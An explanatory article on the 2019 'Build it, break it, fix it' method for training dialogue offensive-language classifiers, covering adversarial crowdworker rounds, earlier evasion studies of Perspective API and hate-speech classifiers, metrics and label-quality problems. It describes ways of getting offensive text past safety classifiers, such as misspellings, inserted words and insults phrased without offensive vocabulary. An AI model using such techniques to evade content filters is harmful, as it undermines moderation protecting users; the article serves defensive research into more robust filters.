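# Build it, break it, fix it: training offensive-language classifiers for dialogue against human attack

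## What problem was the protocol meant to solve, and where did the idea come from?

An offensive-language classifier is a program that labels text, in the simplest case as either "offensive" or "safe". Publishers and social networks use such programs because abusive comments arrive faster than human moderators can deal with them. In dialogue, where a person exchanges messages with a chatbot or another person, a classifier can screen users' messages before they reach the other party and a chatbot's replies before they reach the user.

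Both uses are difficult because some people want the offensive message to get through. "Build it, break it, fix it" trains a classifier with those people in mind. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to write offensive messages that the current classifier would mark as safe. They then retrained the classifier on those messages and had the workers try to fool the new version. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook AI Research and the fourth, Bharath Chintagunta, at Virginia Tech. The paper appeared in November 2019 at a conference on natural language processing in Hong Kong.

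### Tay and the early evasion studies

Developers usually evaluate a classifier by training it on part of the labelled data and counting how often it labels the rest correctly. This measures how well it handles messages like those it was trained on, but gives little indication of how well it handles messages from users who are trying to evade it.

Dinan and colleagues cite Microsoft's experimental chatbot Tay as an example of people deliberately making a text-generating system produce offensive language. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Microsoft released Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016 and shut it down in less than 24 hours, after it produced racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. By Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for its "offensive and hurtful tweets". Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017),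 in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, treat Tay as learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that developers who expose such software to the public take on an extra burden of care. Because Tay was a chatbot and not a classifier, the episode is better evidence of how the public behaves than of how well any detector works.

A year later, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a detector could be fooled. Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw, gives a comment a toxicity score. It had been trained on a large body of comments, each rated by a panel of ten people. The researchers took nine toxic phrases from the service's demonstration website and slightly changed the spelling or punctuation of the offending words, in ways a human reader would still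 understand. They could only enter a phrase and see its score. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Perspective also made the opposite error, scoring the phrases between 65% and 84% when they were negated and no longer insulting. Nine hand-picked phrases can't establish a failure rate, but the results suggest that the score depended heavily on whether certain words appeared in their usual form.

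In a more systematic test, *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt seven published hate-speech classifiers and first measured how well each one worked on datasets it had not been trained on. The six two-class models reached F1 scores (a measure explained below) of 0.70 to 0.86 on held-back messages from their own training datasets, but only 0.11 to 0.51 on the other datasets. The two models trained on Wikipedia comments, which Dinan and colleagues would also start from, fell from 0.86 to between 0.24 and 0.50 on Twitter data. Some of this drop surely comes from differences in labelling, since one dataset marks personal attacks and another marks racism and sexism, but a developer who had seen only the 0.86 would have had no warning of it.

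They then attacked the models with six simple, automatic ways of altering a hateful message. All seven models proved vulnerable, though to different degrees. A combination of two kinds of alteration took every model that works on whole words to an F1 of 0.01 or below, and took the two models that work on characters from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Perspective had improved since the earlier study, and the old alterations no longer worked nearly as well. The new combination still pushed all nine of the earlier phrases below 0.40, the level under which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic. (The arms race went on after that. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found "troubling shortcomings" in a later version. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026.)

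Gröndahl and colleagues also tried to repair the classifiers by adding automatically altered copies of the training messages to the training data and retraining. This restored most of the lost performance against several of the alterations, but almost none against one of them in the word-based models. So retraining on attacks could help, at least when the attacks used in training resembled later ones.

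All these attacks disguise an existing message. A person can also write a new message that is offensive because of its meaning and contains no bad words, which no program of the time could do reliably. Dinan and colleagues make a related point about automatic attacks in general. Researchers can alter a picture slightly without changing what it shows, but a small edit to a sentence may change its meaning a great deal, and a human will notice the change where a weaker model will not. They therefore decided to have people try to break the classifier.

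### The first classifier and its training data

Dinan and colleagues trained their first classifier, which people would then try to break, on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a public dataset that the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw drew from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The version they used comes from a 2018 competition and has six classes of toxic comment (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate) and a non-toxic class. They merged the six into a single offensive class and called the rest safe. They used 114,656 comments for training, 15,958 for choosing settings and 15,957 for testing, and about 10% of the comments were offensive. Each comment appears without the discussion around it, and the editors who wrote the comments were presumably not trying to get past a classifier.

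The researchers compared two kinds of model on this data. The simpler one, fastText, represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned beforehand from Wikipedia text. It averages the vectors of all the words in a message, then applies a linear layer (a weighted sum) to the average to classify the message. Averaging ignores word order, so two messages with the same words in a different order always get the same label.

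The other model is BERT, a large transformer neural network that its developers had already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. Dinan and colleagues used the "base" size, which has 12 layers. They added a linear layer on top of the network's output for a special marker at the start of the message, then fine-tuned the whole network by adjusting its weights on the labelled comments. A transformer's layers relate each word to the others in the message, so the classification can depend on how the words combine.

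### Precision, recall and F1

To compare the two models one needs a measure, and the choice of measure turns out to matter a good deal. Suppose there are 1,000 messages, of which 100 are offensive. A classifier flags 80 of them, and 60 of the flagged messages really are offensive. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, 60/80 or 75%. Its recall is the share of offensive messages that it flags, 60/100 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

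F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.667

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers. A classifier that flagged every message would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, for an F1 of only about 18%.

This is the F1 for the offensive class, and the F1 for the safe class is calculated the same way. The classifier in the example passes 920 messages as safe, 880 of them correctly, so its safe-class F1 is about 96.7%. Weighted F1 averages the two figures according to how common each class is. Here it is 0.9 × 96.7 + 0.1 × 66.7, or 93.7%, even though the classifier missed 40 of the 100 offensive messages. A program that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 of 85.3% on these messages and an offensive-class F1 of zero.

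The same thing happens with the real classifiers:

| Model | F1, offensive class | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| BERT | 83.4 | 96.7 |

The two models are less than two points apart on the weighted measure, which makes fastText look like a good filter, but they are twelve points apart on the offensive class. Dinan and colleagues compared their work with a 2018 system by Khatri and colleagues, who had reported only a weighted figure of 95.4. Dinan and colleagues report both measures but prefer the offensive-class F1 because the classifier is meant to catch offensive messages.

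They chose BERT as their starting classifier and labelled it A0. On the Wikipedia test set, which is made up of ordinary comments, A0 had a precision of 85.3% and a recall of 81.5%, so it missed nearly one offensive comment in five.

### Four predecessors

The idea of inviting people to find a system's mistakes is older than the 2019 paper. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), which Dinan and colleagues do not cite, is the predecessor closest in subject. It considers a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Such pages make up less than 0.1% of the web. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, someone checking pages at random will have to go through about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed. Checking the pages on which the classifier is least certain finds errors faster, but it misses the errors that worried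 the researchers, where the classifier is confident and wrong, because nothing in its output would lead anyone to look there.

The researchers paid crowdworkers to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The reward was up to 50 cents a page and rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. The design took several attempts. In the first version, workers had to wait for human judges to tell them whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers looked for the easy errors, which were harmless pages flagged as hateful, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, so that workers looking for missed hate speech were not paid for false alarms.

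In the final version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted against the hate-speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because workers could see the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless, whereas most errors in the sample were near misses. A model trained on the errors workers found could also learn to classify them, which suggests that they followed patterns. But Attenberg and colleagues did not retrain the classifier under attack. They left open how best to use the errors, and warned that training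 a model on too many of its worst mistakes can harm it.

The protocol's name comes from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a programming contest with three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first wrote a program to a specification that included security goals. They then looked for defects in each other's programs and submitted a test case to prove each one. In the last phase, the builders repaired their programs and won back points when one repair fixed several reported defects. A security flaw counted four times as much as an ordinary bug, and breakers who found the same defect shared the points for it, which gave them a reason to look where others had not.

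Three contests in 2015 drew 116 teams. Programs written in C and C++ were the most efficient but were more likely to contain a security flaw, almost entirely because of memory errors. Teams that had also built a qualifying program were significantly better at finding security flaws in other teams' programs. Specialised bug-finding tools gave no significant advantage.

Two features of this contest do not carry over to offensive language. Most reported bugs could be checked automatically against a reference program, but there is no equivalent check for whether a message is offensive. Repairing a program also showed which failures had a common cause. In one contest, 375 repairs resolved 2,252 test cases. Retraining a classifier changes all of its behaviour at once, so the developer has to test again to find out what has been fixed.

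*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied the contest to language software. The main task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers took a real sentence and changed it slightly to make a pair, for example "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", both positive. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. The change was kept small so that the cause of the failure could be identified.

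Each of the six systems failed on between 24% and 29% of the pairs, and the pairs that broke one system tended to break the others. The two breaking teams that devised a variety of linguistic changes scored 31.2 and 28.7 on the organisers' scale, while the two that relied largely on automatic generation scored 19.3 and 7.5. This result favours human breakers, though it comes from only four teams. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels for their own sentences questionable, and recommended that outsiders check them in future. The contest had no fixing phase, so it could not show whether any of the systems would have improved.

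The fourth predecessor did include retraining. It came from the same laboratory as the 2019 paper, and Jason Weston was an author of both. In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to train a dragon in a text adventure game. A worker wrote a command in plain English and the actions the dragon should take, and saw at once whether the existing model could already handle it. After each round, the researchers trained a separate model on each worker's examples, scored it on everyone else's, and paid a bonus to the workers with the best models. They then pooled all the examples as the starting point for the next round. They ran five rounds of 30 workers and called the method Mechanical Turker Descent, after Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk.

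For the same total pay, the better of their two model designs reached an accuracy of 0.418 with this method and 0.334 with examples collected in the ordinary way, a gain of 8.4 points. Accuracy was 0.402 when the researchers held workers to ten examples a round, and 0.386 when they also stopped showing workers the model's answers. On these figures, seeing the model's answers added 1.6 points, and more than half of the gain remained without it, in a version that still had the leaderboard and the bonus. Dinan and colleagues kept the feedback from the model but dropped the contest between workers, and their workers earned points with no cash value. The dragon game is therefore weaker support for writing against a model than the headline comparison suggests. Later studies tested directly whether writing against a model helps.

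Dinan and colleagues describe their contribution mainly by comparison with the two contests. They replace the expert teams with crowdworkers and the programmers' repairs with retraining, and they repeat the whole sequence. The novelty is narrower when compared with all four predecessors. Attenberg and colleagues had already used crowdworkers to attack a classifier for offensive content, and Yang and colleagues had already combined crowdworkers, retraining and multiple rounds. But none of the four had retrained a classifier on the attacks that beat it and then asked people to beat it again.

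## How does one round work, and what do its labels mean?

In each round, the crowdworkers try to fool the current classifier (the break-it phase), and then the researchers retrain it (the fix-it phase). The first round starts with A0, the classifier trained on Wikipedia comments.

### The break-it phase

The worker has to write a message from scratch that they believe is "not ok" but that the system marks as "ok". Dinan and colleagues explained "ok" as "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They wanted to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definition of each, and they mentioned the stranger online to imitate a public forum. In the dataset, a message counts as offensive if its writer thinks it fails this test.

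This broad definition covers slurs and threats, but also remarks that are too personal for a stranger. "How much do you weigh?" would probably count, though few people would call it toxic on a Wikipedia discussion page. A0 was trained on comments sorted into classes such as threat, insult and obscenity, so the workers are testing it against a different definition. Some of the messages that get past A0 will reflect that difference rather than a weakness in how it handles language. The effect may be quite large, since A0 caught only 58% of the offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to fool, compared with 81.5% of the offensive Wikipedia comments. The chattier style of the new messages presumably explains part of that drop.

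To get a variety of messages, the researchers gave workers a topic half the time. They drew the topics from a crowdsourced list of 1,365 subjects for general conversation, including commuting, Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Without assigned topics, many workers would probably have kept writing about the same few subjects.

Suppose a worker in round 1 gets the topic Gouda cheese and types "Only an idiot eats Gouda." The classifier, A0, marks the message as not ok, and the worker has one attempt left. The worker drops the insulting word and writes "I'd have a better conversation with the cheese." A0 marks this message as safe, and the worker earns a point. Workers get two tries for each point and can earn up to five points in a session. The researchers allowed the second try so that workers could learn from the feedback where the classifier was weak.

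Workers see a verdict and a running total of points, but not how confident the classifier was. The researchers who attacked Perspective in 2017, by contrast, could read its toxicity score after every change of spelling. The workers are more like users of a real platform, who see only whether their message appears. But those users can try more than twice, so the task may understate what a patient attacker could do.

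The points carry no pay, though workers could get a bonus for good effort.

### From messages to training data

Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 successful messages in each of the three single-turn rounds. Failed attempts don't count, so the set includes the remark about the cheese but not the remark about idiots. Every adversarial message is in the set because A0 missed it, so A0's recall on these messages is zero by construction and doesn't measure how bad A0 is.

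The researchers divided each round's messages into 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. If the cheese message lands in the training portion, the next classifier learns from it. If it lands in the validation portion, the researchers use it to help decide which version of the classifier to keep. If it lands in the test portion, the new classifier does not see it during training, and the researchers use it to help test whether the classifier can now catch remarks of this kind.

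A classifier trained only on offensive messages could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The researchers therefore added nine safe messages for every offensive one, roughly the ratio in the Wikipedia comments. They took the safe messages from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other by discussing their interests.

| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
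|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, one round | 800 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe, one round | 7,200 | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Offensive, three rounds | 2,400 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Safe, three rounds | 21,600 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 27,000 |

A test with 100 offensive messages gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a classifier catches 50 of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Pooling the three rounds narrows the interval to about 44% to 56%. These intervals assume that the messages are independent, but one worker could contribute several, and the paper does not mention keeping each worker's messages on the same side of the train/test split. If some workers' messages are on both sides, a classifier may score a little better on the test because it has learned from other messages by the same people.

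The ratio of nine to one also affects the results. Take a classifier that catches 80% of offensive messages and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. With nine safe messages to each offensive one, its precision is

0.80 / (0.80 + 9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

and its F1 is about 81%. If there were 99 safe messages to each offensive one, the same classifier would have a precision of about 29% and an F1 of about 42%. So the F1 scores are useful for comparing two classifiers on the same test, but they are a poor guide to how many harmless messages a moderator would find in the queue.

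### The fix-it phase

After each round, the researchers train a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments and the training messages from every round so far. A1 uses the 8,000 training messages from round 1, A2 uses those from the first two rounds, and A3 uses those from all three. They all have the same BERT design as A0. Keeping the earlier data makes a classifier less likely to lose its ability to catch earlier kinds of message as it learns to catch the latest kind.

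After round 1, the Wikipedia comments so outnumber the new messages that random draws from the combined data would produce a new message only 6.5% of the time, and an adversarial one only about once in 150 draws. The researchers therefore use a mixing weight to set how often training draws from each dataset, and they tune it on the validation messages. Dinan and colleagues released an example command with the data that gives some idea of the proportions, though it is for a different transformer. It uses both new single-turn datasets, with 60% of the draws from Wikipedia, 20% from the adversarial rounds and 20% from the standard collection described below. At those weights, each message in the adversarial dataset comes up about 1.6 times as often as each Wikipedia comment.

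During training, the classifier assigns each message a probability of being offensive. The training procedure then adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single message is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. For the cheese message, whose correct label is "offensive", the loss is about 2.3 if the classifier gives it a 10% probability of being offensive and about 0.1 if it gives 90%. A message that the classifier gets confidently wrong therefore affects the weights much more than one it already gets right. This makes messages that beat the previous classifier attractive for training, but it also means that mislabeled messages can do harm out of proportion to their number.

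The last step is to adjust the final bias, a constant *b* that the classifier adds to its score for the offensive class. Raising *b* makes the classifier flag more messages without changing how it ranks them by offensiveness. Adding *b* moves the threshold for flagging a message from an original probability of 50% to 1/(1 + e^*b*), which is about 27% when *b* = 1. The researchers also used the validation messages to choose the *b* that gave the highest offensive-class F1. Because that F1 depends on the ratio of safe to offensive messages, a platform where only one message in a hundred is offensive would have to set the bias again.

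From round 2 on, a message counts only if both A0 and the most recent classifier mark it as safe. The most recent classifier is A1 in round 2 and A2 in round 3. A0 seldom made a difference, since it alone stopped fewer than 1% of the messages that workers submitted in those rounds. Round 3 didn't use A1, so a message that got through had not necessarily beaten it. When the researchers later ran A1 on the 100 offensive test messages from that round, it caught 22 of them.

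### The standard collection

To test whether writing against a classifier helps, the researchers also collected messages written without one. They gave crowdworkers otherwise identical instructions but asked them only to submit messages they considered offensive, with no system to beat. The researchers again collected 3,000 messages and treated each successive 1,000 as a round, although this task has no real rounds. They added safe messages in the same ratio, combined the data with the Wikipedia comments, and trained S1, S2 and S3 in the same way. The only difference in training was that they tuned these classifiers on standard validation messages instead of adversarial ones.

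The two collections have the same number of messages, but the adversarial one probably took more work. The standard task counts every offensive message, while the adversarial task discards each attempt that the classifier catches, and the classifier catches more attempts in later rounds. The paper also mentions topics only for the adversarial collection. If workers on the standard task had no topics, some of the differences between the two sets of messages may come from the topics rather than the classifier.

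A later paper gives different sizes for both datasets. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, count 8,000 offensive messages in the standard collection and 16,000 messages in the adversarial one. This is odd, because Emily Dinan and Jason Weston were authors of both papers. There is no sign of a second, larger collection. The project page for the later paper, ParlAI's *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, gives a training command that loads the two datasets released in 2019. (ParlAI is a software platform for dialogue research.)

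Later studies that used the release favour the smaller figures. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) reports 24,000 training, 3,000 validation and 3,000 test messages in each dataset, including safe messages. Another Google study, *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023), gives the same split and reports that around 10% of the validation and test messages are offensive. That is about 300 offensive messages in each set, which matches the 2019 paper. The original results also fit the smaller figures, because recall on the test for any single round is always a whole percentage, as it must be if the test has 100 offensive messages.

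The correct figure is 3,000 offensive messages in each dataset. A single round has 8,000 training messages, including safe ones, which may be where the 8,000 comes from, and 16,000 is twice that. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the adversarial dataset should be twice the size of the standard one.

### How reliable is the offensive label?

The researchers checked the safe messages more strictly than the offensive ones. Two crowdworkers independently reviewed each message from ConvAI2 and labelled it safe, while an offensive message needed only its writer's judgment. Dinan and colleagues report that the messages from both collections were clearly offensive, but they don't say how often a second reader agreed with the writer. They had people annotate 200 of the messages without knowing which collection each came from, and the results they report cover only the kind of language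 and the kind of offence.

A second opinion matters more here than in ordinary data collection because the classifier's output determines which messages go into the dataset. A harmless message will nearly always get past the classifier, so a worker with an unusual idea of what is offensive will earn points easily. So will a worker who makes no effort, like some of those in the study by Attenberg and colleagues. The 2019 workers had less reason to cheat, since their points were worth nothing, but honest disagreement about what is offensive affects the data in the same way as cheating.

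A short calculation shows how the problem can grow. Let *e* be the share of submitted messages that most other people would find harmless, and let *m* be the share of truly offensive messages that the classifier misses. If all the harmless messages get through, their share of the collected data is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*)

Suppose *e* is 5%. If the classifier misses 70% of offensive messages, about 7% of the collected data will have the wrong label. If retraining cuts the miss rate to 15%, the share of wrong labels rises to about 26%, even though the workers are just as careful. These inputs are invented, and the true value of *e* is unknown. But unless workers become more careful from round to round, later rounds should have a larger share of wrong labels than the first.

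*Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery*, a paper by Google researchers, reports some doubtful labels in the released data. The researchers trained a language model to classify the messages, took validation messages that it got wrong, and used a method called TracIn to look for the training message that had most influenced each mistake. TracIn compares gradients. A message's gradient is a list of numbers that describes how training on that message would change the model. If a training message and a validation message have similar gradients, training on the first strongly affects how the model classifies the second.

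When the model flagged a safe message about a girlfriend who loves to hunt, the most influential training message was "that sounds like bad coffee", which was labeled offensive. When it flagged a safe message about bathing once a month, the most influential training message was "i am a plumber such a dirty job but somebody gotta do it", which was also labeled offensive. Some of the safe labels were questionable too. One training message labeled safe was "i have great memories of sleeping with my cousin in new hampshire", perhaps because the reviewers pictured a family holiday.

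The researchers suspected that mistakes like these came from "questionably labeled examples" rather than a failure to learn the task. They also noted that reasonable people may disagree about what is acceptable. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

The same study gives an idea of how much harm wrong labels can do. The researchers took samples of 1,000 training messages, half of them offensive, and reversed 30% of the labels at random. On the adversarial dataset, average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.91 to 0.19 for a model with 220 million parameters, but only from 0.96 to 0.83 for one with 62 billion. BERT-base is smaller than either, which suggests that wrong labels could harm it badly too. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers trained only a short prompt, whereas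 Dinan and colleagues trained the whole network. Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. They will tend to occur in borderline messages, and the selection by the classifier will put more of them in the offensive class.

How much do people usually disagree about offence? According to Mozes and colleagues, who cite the 2017 work behind the Wikipedia comments, agreement between crowdworkers on online toxicity is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which they use in their own study, correct for the agreement that would occur by chance:

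α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the annotators agree no more often than chance. If two people read the same 1,000 messages and each flag 100, by chance they would disagree on about 18% of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 180. An alpha of 0.5 means that they disagree on half as many, or 90. Both then flag the same 55 messages, and each flags 45 that the other considers fine.

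Agreement on the 2019 data could be higher or lower than this. The writers were trying to be offensive, which should make agreement more likely than for comments people happened to post. But in the adversarial task they were also avoiding the words that make offence easy to recognise.

Xu and colleagues were more careful when they collected new conversations a year later, and had three other annotators verify the labels. They also had workers estimate how many people would object to each chatbot reply, from almost nobody to more than half the population. That seems a better way to handle a message like the one about the cheese, which some people would find rude and others would take as a joke.

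### Two classes from two sources

The other problem is that the safe and offensive messages come from different sources. A classifier can reduce its loss by using any feature that separates the two classes, even one unrelated to offence. People in ConvAI2 conversations introduce themselves and talk about their jobs, pets and hobbies, while someone writing an offensive message is probably more likely to make a remark about the reader. A classifier could do fairly well on this test by treating talk about oneself as safe and remarks about the reader as offensive, but it would then make many mistakes on messages from other sources.

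Later results confirm that the two classes are easy to separate, but they don't show why. In the Google study of mislabelled data, the largest model reached an average precision of 0.98 on the standard dataset and 0.96 on the adversarial one after seeing 1,000 messages with their original labels. Mozes and colleagues needed only 80 examples to beat the 2019 BERT result on the adversarial dataset. These high scores are weaker evidence that most of the labels are right than they seem, because the models may be partly sorting messages by source. If so, a model's prediction can match the label even when a worker submitted a harmless message as offensive.

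Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this worry. S3 learned from 24,000 new messages in which everything from ConvAI2 was safe and everything that workers had written on request was offensive. If it had merely learned to flag whatever did not look like ConvAI2, it should have flagged most of the adversarial messages too, but it caught only 8 of the 100 offensive messages in the round 3 test. This isn't a clean comparison, because those messages had already got past A2, which had learned from the same kind of small talk. A2 may have already caught the messages least like ConvAI2.

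Some features of the protocol also make it harder for a classifier to rely on a message's source. In the Wikipedia comments, both classes come from the same discussion pages, so the source doesn't help to tell them apart. Topic is a weak clue too, because with 1,365 topics and a prompt half the time, the 3,000 adversarial messages contain on average about one prompted message per topic. And if A1 treated all talk about hobbies as safe, workers in round 2 could earn points by putting an insult into a message about hobbies, and A2 would then train on the result, a correction that the standard collection lacks.

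A better test would use safe and offensive messages written by the same people on the same subjects. The break-it phase could have produced some of these, but workers only try to write offensive messages that the classifier will label safe, not safe messages that it will label offensive, such as "this heat is killing me". Every false alarm in the tests on the new data is therefore a piece of friendly small talk labeled offensive. A classifier could have high precision on those tests and still flag many angry but acceptable messages on a real platform.

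## How often did workers fool the classifier in each round?

Workers easily fooled A0 in round 1, earning an average of 4.56 points out of five. The average fell to 2.56 in round 2, when they also had to fool A1, and to 1.6 in round 3, when they faced A2. Dinan and colleagues then ran a multi-turn round, in which workers had to continue a conversation with an offensive reply that A3 would mark as safe, and the average rose to 2.89.

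The paper's appendix also reports the pass rate, the share of all submitted messages that every classifier in the loop marked as safe.

| Round | Classifiers to fool | Average score (out of 5) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | A0 and A1 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | A0 and A2 | 1.6 | 18.3% |
| Multi-turn | A0 and A3 | 2.89 | 76.8% |

The pass rates suggest how many attempts the adversarial dataset took. If every message that got through ended up in the dataset, workers needed about 1,350 attempts to produce 1,000 messages in round 1, about 3,200 in round 2 and about 5,500 in round 3. That is roughly 10,000 attempts for 3,000 messages, so about 70% of what workers wrote was left out.

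### Why the score and the pass rate differ

The pass rate counts messages, whereas the score counts points, and workers have two tries at each point. Suppose that every try gets past the classifiers with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on the try before. A worker then loses a point only if both tries fail, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². The probability of winning the point is

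1 − (1 − *p*)²

and the expected score is five times that. In round 1, *p* was 0.743, so both tries would fail about 6.6% of the time and the average score should be 4.67. The same calculation gives 2.63 for round 2 and 1.66 for round 3. These are close to the reported scores of 4.56, 2.56 and 1.6, so in the single-turn rounds the two measures seem to describe the same attempts.

The reported scores are all slightly lower than the formula predicts, probably because *p* varies with the worker's skill and the topic's difficulty. Workers who succeed on the first try don't need a second, so second tries come mostly from weaker workers and harder topics.

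The two measures give an estimate of the size of this effect. In round 2, workers won 51.2% of the points and 31.1% of their attempts succeeded, so they made about 1.65 attempts per point (0.512/0.311). Since only workers who fail the first attempt make a second, about 65% of first attempts must have failed and 35% succeeded. To reach 51.2% overall, about a quarter of second attempts must have succeeded. Second attempts therefore succeeded less often than first attempts, even though workers had by then seen the classifier's prediction. This feedback may still have helped, because only workers who had just failed made a second attempt. The estimate also assumes that workers finished their sessions and used every attempt they had.

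The second try also makes the classifiers' improvement look smaller. Between rounds 1 and 3 the pass rate fell by 75%, but the average score fell by only 65%. With more tries the improvement would look smaller still. At the round 3 pass rate of 18.3%, someone with ten independent tries would get at least one message through 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person might learn from each failure or run out of ideas, but that pass rate still gives little protection on a platform where people can keep trying.

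People still confuse the two kinds of measure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine success rates in red teaming, where people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave. They criticise a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. For each harmful request, the study sampled 392 responses with its own method and picked the most promising, but took only one response with the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages couldn't show which method was better. For the same reason, a worker score from the 2019 study shouldn't be compared with a later study's success rate per message.

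### The multi-turn figures don't fit together

For the multi-turn round, the formula gives an expected score of 4.73 for a pass rate of 76.8%. The reported score is 2.89, which would correspond to a pass rate of about 35%.

This gap is far too big to be explained by differences between workers, and the two figures can't both describe the same set of completed sessions. A score of 2.89 means that workers won 57.8% of the available points. If 76.8% of their attempts succeeded, they made only about 75 attempts for every 100 available points, but they had to attempt each point at least once. Even if no second try had ever succeeded, a pass rate of 76.8% would give an average score of 4.34.

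The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Many workers may have left early, and the conversations they never reached may have counted as zero. For this to make the formula match the reported score, the average worker would have had to complete only about three of the five conversations. The researchers may also have calculated the score and the pass rate from different batches of messages, or calculated the pass rate later with a different version of the classifier. Or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

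A record of every attempt would probably settle the question. The project page by Dinan and colleagues lists the collected messages but no log of failed attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct problems with success rates afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs, and this looks like an example.

By both measures, the multi-turn round was easier for workers than round 3. Dinan and colleagues attribute this to the conversation, which workers could use to suggest something offensive without saying it outright. The measures differ on how much easier the round was, and I would not rely on either for that. It was slightly easier than round 2 by average score, but slightly easier than round 1 by pass rate. The pass rate result would mean that three rounds of retraining had left the classifier about as easy to fool in conversation as A0 had been on single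 messages.

### Were the workers getting worse?

Scores in the single-turn rounds could have fallen because the classifiers improved or because the workers got worse, perhaps from boredom or tiredness. A0 helps separate these explanations because it never changed and judged every message in every round. Dinan and colleagues' appendix breaks down the attempts by which classifier flagged them, so readers can compare A0 with the newest classifier on the same messages.

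| Round | Share of attempts that A0 flagged | Share that the newest classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 25.7% (A0) |
| 2 | 24.3% | 68.4% (A1) |
| 3 | 16.9% | 81.0% (A2) |
| Multi-turn | 5.5% | 21.8% (A3) |

Workers did not get worse at evading A0, the original classifier. It caught about the same share of their insults in round 2 as in round 1, and a smaller share in round 3. If A0 had been the only classifier to fool, the formula would give an average score of about 4.70 in round 2 and 4.86 in round 3. This is evidence against fatigue as the reason workers' scores fell. If fatigue had made them careless, they would probably have written more obvious insults, and A0 would have caught more of them.

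A tired worker might instead have kept repeating a trick from round 1. Those messages would still get past A0 but not A2, and the score would have fallen because A2 had learned the trick. If workers had stopped trying and sent harmless messages, A0 would rarely have flagged them, but the newer classifiers would presumably have passed most of them too, so the pass rate would have gone up.

Comparing the classifiers on the same messages gives stronger evidence than the scores, because differences between the workers in each round can't explain why the newer classifier caught more. A1 flagged 59% of the messages that got past A0 in round 2, and A2 flagged 78% of those that got past A0 in round 3. The multi-turn figures deserve less trust because they come from the same breakdown as the puzzling 76.8%.

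Workers were trying to write only offensive messages, so a classifier that had become more likely to flag any message, offensive or not, would also have lowered their scores. Catching more of their messages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier was better at telling offensive messages from inoffensive ones.

### What else changed between rounds

Dinan and colleagues don't report whether the same people took part in each round. New workers might have been worse at coming up with subtle insults, even if they could avoid the obvious ones that A0 caught. If the same people came back, practice probably raised their scores and hid some of the classifiers' improvement.

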